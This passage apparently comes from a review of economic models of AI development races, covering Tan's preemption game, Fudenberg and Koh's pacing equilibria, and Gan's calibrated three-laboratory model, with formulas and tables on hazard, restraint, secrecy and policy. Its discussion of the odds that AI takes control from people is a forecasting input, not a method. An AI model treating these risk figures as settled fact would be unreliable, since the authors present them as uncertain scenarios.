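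According to Tan, a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that restraint can be stable when a disaster would do more harm than the first mover would gain. Tan replies that RAND models the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one, where the rival accelerates by default. That default sets $\Delta$ to zero. He accepts that it can fail. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can ignore the race and wait until deployment is worthwhile. But Tan expects the danger to return near the end, when a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

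Real laboratories probably fall between the extremes. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less, so its restraint lowers the risk by much less than a rule that applied to all of them would. $\Delta$ could be small enough for something close to Tan's result to hold if there are many rivals, but it could be large if there are only two and they watch each other closely.

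### Sharing the prize or the liability

Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by sharing the prize or by penalizing the leader for unsafe deployment. The incentive to preempt weakens only slowly as the follower's share grows. In the example, leading remains better than following until the follower gets about 44 percent of the value. The share must be about 48 percent to raise the race's threshold to the level that is best for both players together. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would take everything, because a country with a well-behaved AGI would still face other catastrophic risks from the technology, such as misuse.

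The alternative is a private penalty that falls on the leader alone and so doesn't cancel. In a winner-takes-all race, it must be twice $D$ to make up for both players' losses, which in the example is 1,000, or ten times what AGI is worth. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much as collateral against a global catastrophe, and sees smaller penalties as partial deterrents. He wants a laboratory to forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, because nobody would be left to collect it after an existential disaster.

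*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) builds on Tan's model and proposes a broker that helps laboratories share computing power and data. It charges them a fee set to cover the extra danger from the faster progress that sharing allows. The paper argues that this would close the suicide region in a finite time. Laboratories could still rush to deploy before then. To make that less likely, the broker would have to start before progress becomes too rapid.

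### Would a smaller disaster stop the race?

Tan argues that a *warning shot*, an AI accident that falls short of an existential catastrophe, will fail to deter the race, though some people expect one to shock rivals into cooperating. His examples include a trading program that sets off a financial crash and a power-grid program that cuts electricity to hospitals. He argues that such an accident might make players think $D$ is larger, but $D$ has no effect on the decision to deploy.

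Players would also learn something from an accident about how likely AGI is to be safe, and that does affect their decision. The effect is weak if the winner takes everything. In the example, the chance of safety would have to fall from 80 percent to below 10 percent before leading stopped being better than following. If the follower gets 40 percent of the value, a fall to 40 percent is enough.

A warning shot gives players more reason to hold back if restraint has any effect on the risk. A player that doubles its estimate of $D$ from 500 to 1,000 needs only a 7-point reduction in risk to justify holding back, instead of 14. If it also lowers its estimate of the chance of safety to 60 percent, it needs 5 points. An accident that both players see may also make each more confident that the other will wait.

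The saviour premium works in the opposite direction. If a player believes it is safer than its rival by 10 points, doubling its estimate of $D$ doubles its premium from 50 to 100. An accident at the rival's laboratory would probably strengthen the player's belief that it is safer, and an accident at its own should weaken it. The effect of a warning shot could therefore depend on whose laboratory had the accident.

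Tan is more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. He writes that a warning shot is unlikely to be decisive unless it changes the payoffs, and that one severe enough to make governments impose liability or prize-sharing could work. He points to the United States and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of extinction, as a sign that greater danger does not slow a race. But rivals could dismiss those expert warnings more easily than an actual accident.

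## When two firms slow down without a regulator

In Tan's race, waiting achieves nothing because the rival deploys anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that may slow down because of the danger, even though each wants only its own profit and neither has signed an agreement. Each firm sees the other's progress and can change speed at any moment. Unlike in Tan's race, a leader that slows down reduces the risk.

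### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it can be measured in years of racing. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional readiness, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot change.

The danger depends only on the more capable firm. The hazard rate is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold and positive once it is above. The hazard rate may rise as the firm moves further above the threshold, but the increase never accelerates. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A leader that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

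If the firms' capabilities are $A_1$ and $A_2$, firm 1 earns $e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$ at each moment. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the rate $\beta$. Fudenberg and Koh assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so both firms earn more when they advance together. When both race, their profits grow at the rate $d = \alpha - \beta$, which is lower than the discount rate $r$.

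Most of the analysis concerns *Markov perfect equilibria*. In these, a firm's speed depends only on the current position (the two capabilities and the threshold), and its strategy must be a best response from every position, including ones the firms never reach. A firm therefore can't rely on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out.

### The racing and pacing strategies

A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firm stands:

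- If it is behind, it races to catch up.
- If it is ahead, it picks its best response to a rival that is catching up. It either waits for the rival or races a little further before waiting, and sometimes it does best to race forever.
- If the firms are level, it races when both are below the threshold, moves at speed $g$ when they are on it, and pauses when they are moderately above it. When they are far above it, it races.

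A leader can wait while its rival catches up without adding to the danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. Once the firms are level, neither can gain a lead by speeding up, because the other would immediately race to keep up and both would rise above the threshold together. Each firm is in effect choosing one speed for both, and it may choose to stay on the threshold because a disaster would end its own profits too.

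Firms using the pacing strategy may still race. If they start too far above the threshold, the lost growth and continuing danger while they wait for safety to catch up outweigh the benefit of waiting, so they race until a disaster occurs.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ everywhere above the threshold. Two firms that slow from racing to pacing give up growth of $(1-g)d$ and avoid a hazard of $\lambda$. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival keeps reducing its profit. These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem.

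When $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)d$, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't pace forever. Either firm could switch to racing and earn at least as much as under joint racing, whatever its rival did. When $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)d$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't, because a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

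If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 1/2$. Setting the time unit to 50 years converts these to annual rates without changing any comparison. Each year that a firm races adds 4 percent to its own profit and takes 2 percent from its rival's, and both firms discount the future at 6 percent a year. The middle range lies between hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year. The hazard starts at zero and rises by about 0.13 percentage points with each year of racing, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of 1.8 percent a year.

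The leader starts at the threshold, with a lead over its rival equal to five years of racing. If it slows to half speed while the rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after ten years. If the rival then slows too, the leader expects 18.5 times its current annual profit. If the rival never slows and the leader has to race again, it expects 17.0 times, slightly less than the 17.2 it expects if it races from the start. Slowing is therefore the better choice only if the leader expects its rival to slow as well.

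### How much racing loses

When the firms start level on the threshold, each earns the same, so their shared starting profit cancels out of any comparison. Pacing carries no risk, and profits grow at the rate $gd$, so it is worth $1/(r - gd)$ times current profit. If both race, profits grow faster but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so racing is worth $1/(r - d + \lambda)$. The share of value lost is

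$$L = 1 - \frac{r - gd}{r - d + \lambda} = \frac{\lambda - (1-g)d}{r - d + \lambda}.$$

In the example, pacing is worth exactly 20 years of current profit. The table shows what racing is worth at different constant hazards.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Share lost by racing | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22.2 | None | Racing |
| 1.0% | 20.0 | 0% | Both |
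| 1.5% | 18.2 | 9% | Both |
| 1.8% | 17.2 | 14% | Both |
| 2.0% | 16.7 | 17% | Both |
| 3.0% | 14.3 | 29% | Pacing |

In the first row, the firms get 11 percent more from racing than from pacing. A planner who set one speed for both would choose racing, so competition destroys no value by this measure, even though the race is certain to end in disaster.

Here $L$ is much smaller than the disaster risk, whereas the two were equal in the 2013 model. At a hazard of 1.8 percent a year, two firms that race forever are certain to meet disaster eventually, with an even chance of it within 39 years, yet they lose only 14 percent. Without the danger, racing would be worth 25 years of profit, a quarter more than pacing. The danger removes only 31 percent of that value because much of the lost profit is far in the future and heavily discounted.

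$L$ also depends on where the firms start. If the hazard is the same but the firms start above the threshold by more than about three years' worth of racing, they would have to pause for more than six years. A planner setting one speed for both would have them race instead, so $L$ is zero even though disaster is again certain.

The racing strategy stops being an equilibrium once the hazard passes $(1-g)\alpha$. Putting that hazard into the formula gives the largest loss at which it still is one:

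$$L_{\max} = \frac{(1-g)\beta}{r + \beta - g\alpha} = \frac{(1-g)\beta}{(1-g)\alpha + (r-d)}.$$

In the example this is 17 percent. Because $r$ is larger than $d$, the ceiling is always below $\beta/\alpha$. Racing can therefore destroy more than half the value of pacing only if a rival's progress takes away more than half as much as a firm's own progress adds. Even then, the ceiling is below one half if firms discount so heavily that $r$ is at least as large as $\alpha$.

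Racing destroys a large share of the value only when firms are patient and grow mainly by taking profit from each other. Suppose $\alpha$ is 4 percent, $\beta$ is 3.8 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent, and a firm that chooses safety advances at a tenth of the speed of one that races. If both firms race, their profits grow by only 0.2 percent a year. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 3.6 percent, where it destroys 63 percent of the value.

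This ceiling depends on the demanding definition of equilibrium. When two firms start level, a firm whose rival will race regardless can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival then takes the lead and sets the hazard. Racing is therefore a best response to racing, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh rule out the racing strategy at high hazards because a firm that got ahead wouldn't want to follow it. If real firms expect each other to race and never find out what a leader would do, they could lose more than $L_{\max}$.

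### Threats, turns and a limit on the danger

Firms may also remember what their rivals did. The best-known strategy that uses this memory is the *grim trigger*, under which both firms pace until one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, this strategy supports permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The result holds for a broad class of profit functions. With the exponential profits used above, it gives the same lower cutoff, so threats can't bring about permanent pacing at a lower level of danger.

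In one case, memory lets both firms do better than they would by pacing. If $r + \lambda$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. The racing firm gains profit faster than discounting and danger reduce its value, and the other firm waits because its own turn will come.

Turn-taking also shows that $L$ can understate the loss, because $L$ here uses the narrower benchmark of one speed for both firms. In the 50-year example, pausing one firm permanently while the other paces would give the pair 39.3 years of profit, slightly less than the 40 they get by pacing together. In the example with a 63 percent loss, it would give them slightly more than pacing together. Where turn-taking works, a firm racing alone would have infinite expected profit, because exponential growth never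 slows in this model. A loss measured as a share of an infinite total means little, so the measured losses are most informative when discounting is strong.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that there is a limit to how dangerous any equilibrium can be, including those that depend on the full history of play. A firm on the threshold can always guarantee itself the value of racing, and it can sometimes guarantee more by pausing. The rival then has the option of waiting for safety and pacing, and since a disaster would end the rival's profits too, its self-interest partly protects the firm that paused. Both firms can count on this higher guaranteed payoff when they consider pausing earlier, and repeating the argument raises the guarantee further.

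If disaster became too likely too soon, the firms' profits would be too low to meet these guarantees. The probability of disaster by any given date therefore has an upper limit. The proof requires a discount rate above $\alpha$ and a safety speed above one half.

The ceiling on the probability of disaster can be loose. Suppose the safety speed is 0.9, the hazard is 5 percent, the discount rate is 6 percent, and profits respond only slightly to progress, with $\alpha$ at 0.4 percent and $\beta$ at 0.2 percent. Racing for 20 years would carry a 63 percent chance of disaster. The formula lowers the maximum to about 50 percent, although pacing would carry no risk. Each firm is guaranteed the equivalent of about 13 years of current profit, while perpetual racing would yield only 9.3, so no equilibrium has the firms racing forever from a level start. The formula guarantees a delay, but it is still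 consistent with the firms starting to race after about 11 years, and the ceiling approaches 100 percent over a long enough period.

At the other extreme, Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome when the firms start level on the threshold, the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and $r + \lambda$ exceeds $(\alpha^2 + \beta^2)/(\alpha - \beta)$. In the 50-year example, the last condition requires $r + \lambda$ to be above 10 percent. But $r + \lambda$ is at most 7 percent when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, so the theorem doesn't rule out other outcomes there.

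### Faster safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer. But where racing remains an equilibrium, faster safety progress can increase the loss it causes. In the main example, with a constant hazard of 1.5 percent, racing loses nothing when safety advances at a quarter of racing speed, because pacing is then so slow that it is worth no more than racing. The loss rises to 9 percent at half speed and nearly 14 percent at five eighths. Above that speed, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

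If the hazard rises in proportion to distance, faster safety progress never removes the racing equilibrium completely. Even as $g$ approaches 1 and safety moves almost as fast as the racers, racing can remain an equilibrium if the hazard rises slowly, because the racers draw away from safety only gradually and stay in the low-risk region for a long time.

Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous years at the end. With a constant hazard, patience does not change the cutoffs but increases the loss from a race. Lowering the discount rate from 6 to 3 percent in the main example raises $L_{\max}$ from 17 to 33 percent.

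### When capabilities are hidden

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's progress. In practice, AI companies run models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag of $T$ years before a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates danger. A firm can then abandon the slower pace and race unseen for $T$ years. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead of $(1-g)T$ that the rival can never close.

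With a constant hazard, racing in secret is worth

$$\left(1 - e^{-aT}\right)\frac{1}{a} + e^{-aT}\,\frac{1}{r - d + \lambda}, \qquad a = r - \alpha + g\beta + \lambda.$$

The value of racing in secret is a weighted average of what racing would be worth if the rival never found out and what it would be worth if the rival found out at once. A longer detection lag puts more weight on the first value. At a hazard of 1.5 percent in the main example, those values are 22.2 and 18.2 years of profit, compared with 20 for pacing, so secret racing is better than pacing when the lag exceeds about 13 years. At a hazard of 1.8 percent, the lag must exceed about 30 years, and from 2 percent on, racing is no better than pacing even if the rival never finds out. Below 1 percent, pacing fails with any lag.

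These lags are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If growth, discounting, safety and danger all moved ten times as fast, a lag of 13 years would shrink to 16 months. In an industry that changes that quickly, a few months of secrecy could matter a great deal.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, such evaluators were the first step in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The law firm also warns that competitors who explicitly agree to slow down risk breaking US antitrust law.

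Slow detection can destroy far more value in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and the danger ends once both firms stop. In their main numerical example, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the hazard is 100 percent a year, $\alpha$ is 50 percent and $\beta$ is 25 percent. Two firms that stop immediately each get the equivalent of ten years of current profit. Two that race until disaster each get about 1.2 years' worth, so $L$ is 88 percent.

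Racing forever is an equilibrium in this example if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, because a firm that stopped first would probably lose everything before its rival noticed. More generally, this cutoff is $(\lambda - d)/(r\alpha)$ years, provided the hazard is above $\alpha$. If the average delay $T$ equals the cutoff, the loss from racing is $\alpha T/(1 + \alpha T)$. Very large losses can therefore persist only when detection is very slow compared with the growth of profits.

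Faster detection doesn't always help if firms doubt that their rivals would ever stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being rational and willing to stop under the right conditions. When detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, two rational firms can still stop together in equilibrium. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Each firm would detect a rival's stop soon enough that it prefers to keep racing until it sees one, so neither stops. When detection takes less than seven months, a firm can be willing to stop first, because a rational rival would follow quickly.

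### The assumptions behind voluntary restraint

Restraint works well in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* partly because only the leading firm creates danger. If a leader at the threshold slows to the pace of safety progress, the hazard stays at zero until a rival passes the threshold. In Gan's model, any laboratory can start a catastrophe, which helps explain why restraint by one laboratory achieves so much less than a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh don't extend their pacing result to three or more firms.

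In their model, safety progresses without the firms devoting any resources to it. If the firms had to produce that progress themselves, each could leave some of the work to the other, since both benefit from the same threshold. Safety would then probably advance more slowly, and the hazard would have to be higher for pacing to be an equilibrium. In Gan's model, by contrast, safety research uses chips that laboratories could otherwise use to serve customers or improve capabilities.

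The model also assumes that developing faster has no direct cost. Real firms pay for chips, electricity and researchers, and a firm that slowed down would save some of that money. Leaving out these costs probably makes racing look more profitable, compared with pacing, than it is.

Finally, both firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is, and staying on it carries no risk. Suppose instead that pacing carried a hazard of 0.5 percent a year while racing still carried 1.8 percent. In the main example, the loss from racing would fall from 14 to 5 percent, because pacing would protect less of what the firms have.

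## How much value a three-laboratory race loses in a calibrated model

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, two firms that race lose at most 17 percent of what they could have earned by pacing. Gan models three laboratories under one group's assumptions about how fast and how dangerous advanced AI development will be, and finds a loss of about 70 percent. The loss falls to about 16 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

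The main assumptions come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, three companies go through a *takeoff period* that lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people during that period.

### Three uses of computing power

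The takeoff period starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The laboratory devotes a share $x$ of it to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. It chooses $x$ once, for the whole period. At full speed, $x$ is 50 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers.

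Research becomes ten times as productive during the takeoff, because AI does more and more of it. Extra computing power helps less, since a laboratory has to quadruple it to double the pace. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff lasts $T$ months, where

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}.$$

A research share of 50 percent gives 18 months. Halving the share adds only four months, because the slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

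Gan distinguishes two kinds of hazard. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up with every month spent at that level. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability moves, however fast or slowly. If $F$ is capability and $\dot F$ is its rate of growth, the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S},$$

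where $h$ is the state hazard and $k$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows steadily and protects every later model. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent share cuts the hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

A slower laboratory is exposed to state hazard for longer, but it reaches each new level of capability with more safety knowledge. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, $V$, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard. At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so $V$ is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month (the figures are rounded). $V$ shrinks as laboratories slow down, because the knowledge they have built up leaves less hazard to remove.

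### Where a racing laboratory stops speeding up

A laboratory that survives the takeoff has a business worth $B$, and one of the $N$ laboratories also wins a commercial prize $\Pi$. In the calibration the prize is three times $B$, so with three laboratories it is half of everything at stake. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. With Gan's value of $\kappa = 0.075$, a one-year lead gives odds of 2.5 to 1. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all of them with nothing.

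Suppose the laboratories are level and one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. It supplies one $N$th of the industry's hazard, so everyone's accumulated hazard rises by $V/N$. The laboratory saves a month of discounting at the rate $r$. It also improves its chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff by a proportion $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the total value. It stops speeding up where the added danger to itself equals these gains:

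$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad \text{or} \quad V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

A common rule moves every laboratory together. One month's earlier arrival then adds the whole of $V$ to the industry's hazard, and the only gain is the saved discounting, because nobody's odds change. Coordinated laboratories therefore stop where

$$V = r.$$

At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, coordinated laboratories accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 percent of hazard. Three racing laboratories accept it only if it removes at least 8.3 percent, a threshold 33 times as high. The hazard externality, $(N-1)r$, accounts for half a point of the 8-point difference, and the contest accounts for the other 7.5.

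### The loss in the main case and the lower one

When the laboratories all choose the same share, they arrive together and the prize goes to one of them whatever their speed. Their total expected payoff is then $e^{-H}e^{-rT}(\Pi + NB)$, where $H$ is the accumulated hazard, and the last factor cancels out of the comparison. Racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 25 percent chance of survival. Under the common rule they take 69 months and survive with a probability of about 94 percent. The share of value lost is

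$$L = 1 - \frac{0.25 \times e^{-0.0025 \times 18}}{0.942 \times e^{-0.0025 \times 69}} = 1 - \frac{0.239}{0.793} \approx 70\%.$$

In Gan's lower case, the common rule leaves a 3.8 percent risk of catastrophe. He doesn't report the coordinated finishing date, but a research share of 0.72 percent implies about 48 months. The race keeps $0.75 \times 0.956 = 0.717$ of the total value, and coordination keeps $0.962 \times 0.886 = 0.853$, so the race loses $L = 16$ percent of what coordination would keep.

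The table also shows the research shares and losses when Gan removes only the contest or only the hazard externality. He reports the shares, and the losses follow from his formulas.

| Risk at full speed | Forces at work | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Contest and externality (race) | 50% | 18 | 75% | 70% |
| 75% | Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% | 23% |
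| 75% | Externality only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 3% |
| 75% | Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 0% |
| 25% | Contest and externality (race) | 50% | 18 | 25% | 16% |
| 25% | Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 8% | 2% |
| 25% | Externality only | 5.2% | 33 | 10% | 3% |
| 25% | Neither (common rule) | 0.72% | 48 | 4% | 0% |

So whether the race destroys most of the value depends on the full-speed risk, which is an input to the model. If the racing speed stays the same, $L$ passes one half when that risk reaches about 57 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, $L$ is about 42 percent.

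Expert estimates fall on both sides of that line. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, also gave 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the model should use a higher number than these last two sources give, because it assumes a full-speed takeoff and they don't. But if the survey medians did apply to a full-speed takeoff, the race would lose at most about 4 percent of the value, even with every laboratory going at full speed.

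### Contest or externality

In the abstract, Gan attributes over 90 percent of the extra risk in the main case to the contest, a figure that depends on removing the contest before the externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. In the lower case, its share is 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent.

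The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm from its speed behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, and the prize is by far the largest of those gains. In the main case, the contest alone would destroy 23 percent of the value to the laboratories and the externality alone 3 percent, but together they destroy 70 percent. How to split that loss between the two forces is partly a matter of convention. Averaging the results from the two orders, but measuring lost value instead of risk, attributes 64 percent of the loss to the contest in the main case and 45 percent in the lower one.

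A policy can therefore target either force. If the contest were half as decisive, the three laboratories would put 8 percent of their computing power into research, finish in 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. The loss would fall from 70 to 40 percent, although each laboratory would still ignore the danger to the others.

### More laboratories

Adding a laboratory raises both parts of the hurdle, because each laboratory then bears a smaller share of the harm its speed causes and has one more rival to take the prize from.

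| Laboratories | Hurdle (per month) | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% | 45% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% | 77% |

Five laboratories divide their computing power the same way four do, with 95 percent for research and 5 percent for safety. They cannot put more into research without cutting safety, because they already leave nothing for customers. No company would choose this, but the model scores a laboratory only on what it has at the end of the takeoff and gives it no income from customers before then.

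In the table, the industry's hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of hazard, the hurdle peaks at three laboratories and then falls. An industry with two laboratories and one with five would face the same hurdle, 7.5 percent, and choose the same speed, but the five would create two and a half times as much hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, total risk rises with each added laboratory.

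Each laboratory in Gan's model brings its own resources, whereas the firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues draw on a fixed pool. Gan's model also has no critical number of firms, because a laboratory loses only its stake in a catastrophe.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

If one of the three laboratories adopts the coordinated research share of 0.06 percent and the other two respond in their own interest, those two cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that would occur if all three adopted the coordinated share.

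When one laboratory restrains its research, the three laboratories' combined loss falls from 70 to 49 percent. But the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. A milder cut, to a research share of 10 percent, lowers the restrained laboratory's payoff by only 1 or 2 percent and raises each rival's by about 40 percent. Restraint therefore benefits the group, but no laboratory has a selfish reason to go first.

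In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a competitor can benefit from committing to caution because its rivals slow down in response. In Gan's model, the rivals' response to a small slowdown by one laboratory depends on the size of the prize, $\Pi$. The rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down. But while a rival's chance of winning is below one half, the increase also makes each month of head start more valuable, which encourages it to speed up. The first effect is stronger if $\Pi/B$ is greater than $N(N-2)$, where $N$ is the number of laboratories. This is always true with two laboratories. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times $B$. The calibration sets it at exactly three times $B$, so the two effects cancel and rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown. With five, the prize would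 have to be worth more than fifteen times $B$, and if it were worth less, the rivals would speed up.

A promise alone wouldn't keep the laboratories to the common rule either, because each would still have reason to speed up. At the coordinated speed, another month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of hazard, and a racing laboratory would speed up unless that month removed 8.3 percent.

### Publishing every finding

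If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, the whole loss would disappear without any limit on speed. All the laboratories would work from the same findings and reach the goal at the same time. Extra research by one laboratory would no longer improve its odds, so there would be no contest.

Complete publication would also remove the externality. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that speeds up gets all of the time it saves but bears only one $N$th of the harm. With a shared frontier, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the shared hazard, each by one $N$th as much as if all the laboratories made the same increase. The two fractions cancel, which leaves $V = r$, the condition for the common rule. Removing only the contest would leave the research share at 0.33 percent, while complete publication would lower it to 0.06 percent.

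The result holds only if laboratories publish all their research immediately. Delaying publication or keeping some research private gives a laboratory a head start and restores part of the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. It omits the income a laboratory gives up when it does research, so we can't use it to tell whether each laboratory would rely on the others to do the work.

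The AI Futures Project applies the same incentive more narrowly, proposing that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. A company that used this share for capability research would fund the work alone and give its competitors the benefits. The group is more hesitant about the United States publishing all its AI research without an international deal.

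Publishing findings also differs from disclosing only how capable each laboratory is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that disclosing capability alone can raise or lower the risk.

### The White House accord in the model

Six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves every laboratory's hurdle at 8.3 percent and doesn't slow the race.

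The audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories do more safety research. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing laboratories would use the added protection to go faster, putting the remaining 75 percent of their computing power into research. The risk would fall only to 54 percent, and the loss, measured against the original benchmark, would be 44 percent instead of 70. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but the laboratories would speed up and bring it back up to 66.

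Limiting speed reduces the loss more. The AI Futures Project suggests minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, a binding 5 percent cap on capability research lowers the risk to 40 percent and the loss to 30 percent, even if safety research stays at its original 5 percent.

Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure the monitoring and oversight themselves. If an auditor found a dangerous AI model and the laboratory shut it down, these numbers wouldn't include the benefit. The calculation supports only the narrower conclusion that more safety effort alone doesn't remove the reasons to race.

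### Testing the calibration

The AI Futures Project offers its figures "for the sake of example" and says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan also presents his results as a scenario, not an estimate. The table shows how the 70 percent loss changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the main case | $L$ |
|---|---|
| Laboratories race at a research share of 25% | 59% |
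| Laboratories race at a research share of 75% | 75% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 12 months, same contest | 74% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 36 months, same contest | 60% |
| Discount rate of 9% a year instead of 3% | 63% |
| Safety research a quarter less productive | 86% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 38% |
| Common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 51% |
| A quarter of the final state hazard persists after the takeoff | 95% |

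Gan assumes the racing speed, a research share of 50 percent, rather than predicting it, and then works out how decisive the contest must be for laboratories to race that fast. The calculation shows that discounting and the hazard externality can't by themselves explain that speed when the risk is 75 percent, but it gives no independent evidence that the contest is that decisive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the assumed shares with Anthropic's 2026 accounts, which imply that at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's spending on computing power went to paying customers. The model gives them 45 percent.

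The productivity of safety research has a larger effect on the loss. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. He infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could reduce the 75 percent risk to about 40 percent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The group's proposed regime, however, would slow development mostly in the late, dangerous stages and push companies toward safer designs and closer monitoring. An early pause alone would probably achieve less, in which case Gan overestimates how productive safety research is.

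The race loses a lot of value only if the danger is serious and time can reduce it. Less productive research would at first increase the loss by this measure, as the table shows. But if safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only prolong the exposure to state hazard, so neither racing nor coordinated laboratories would slow down, and the race would lose no value compared with coordination.

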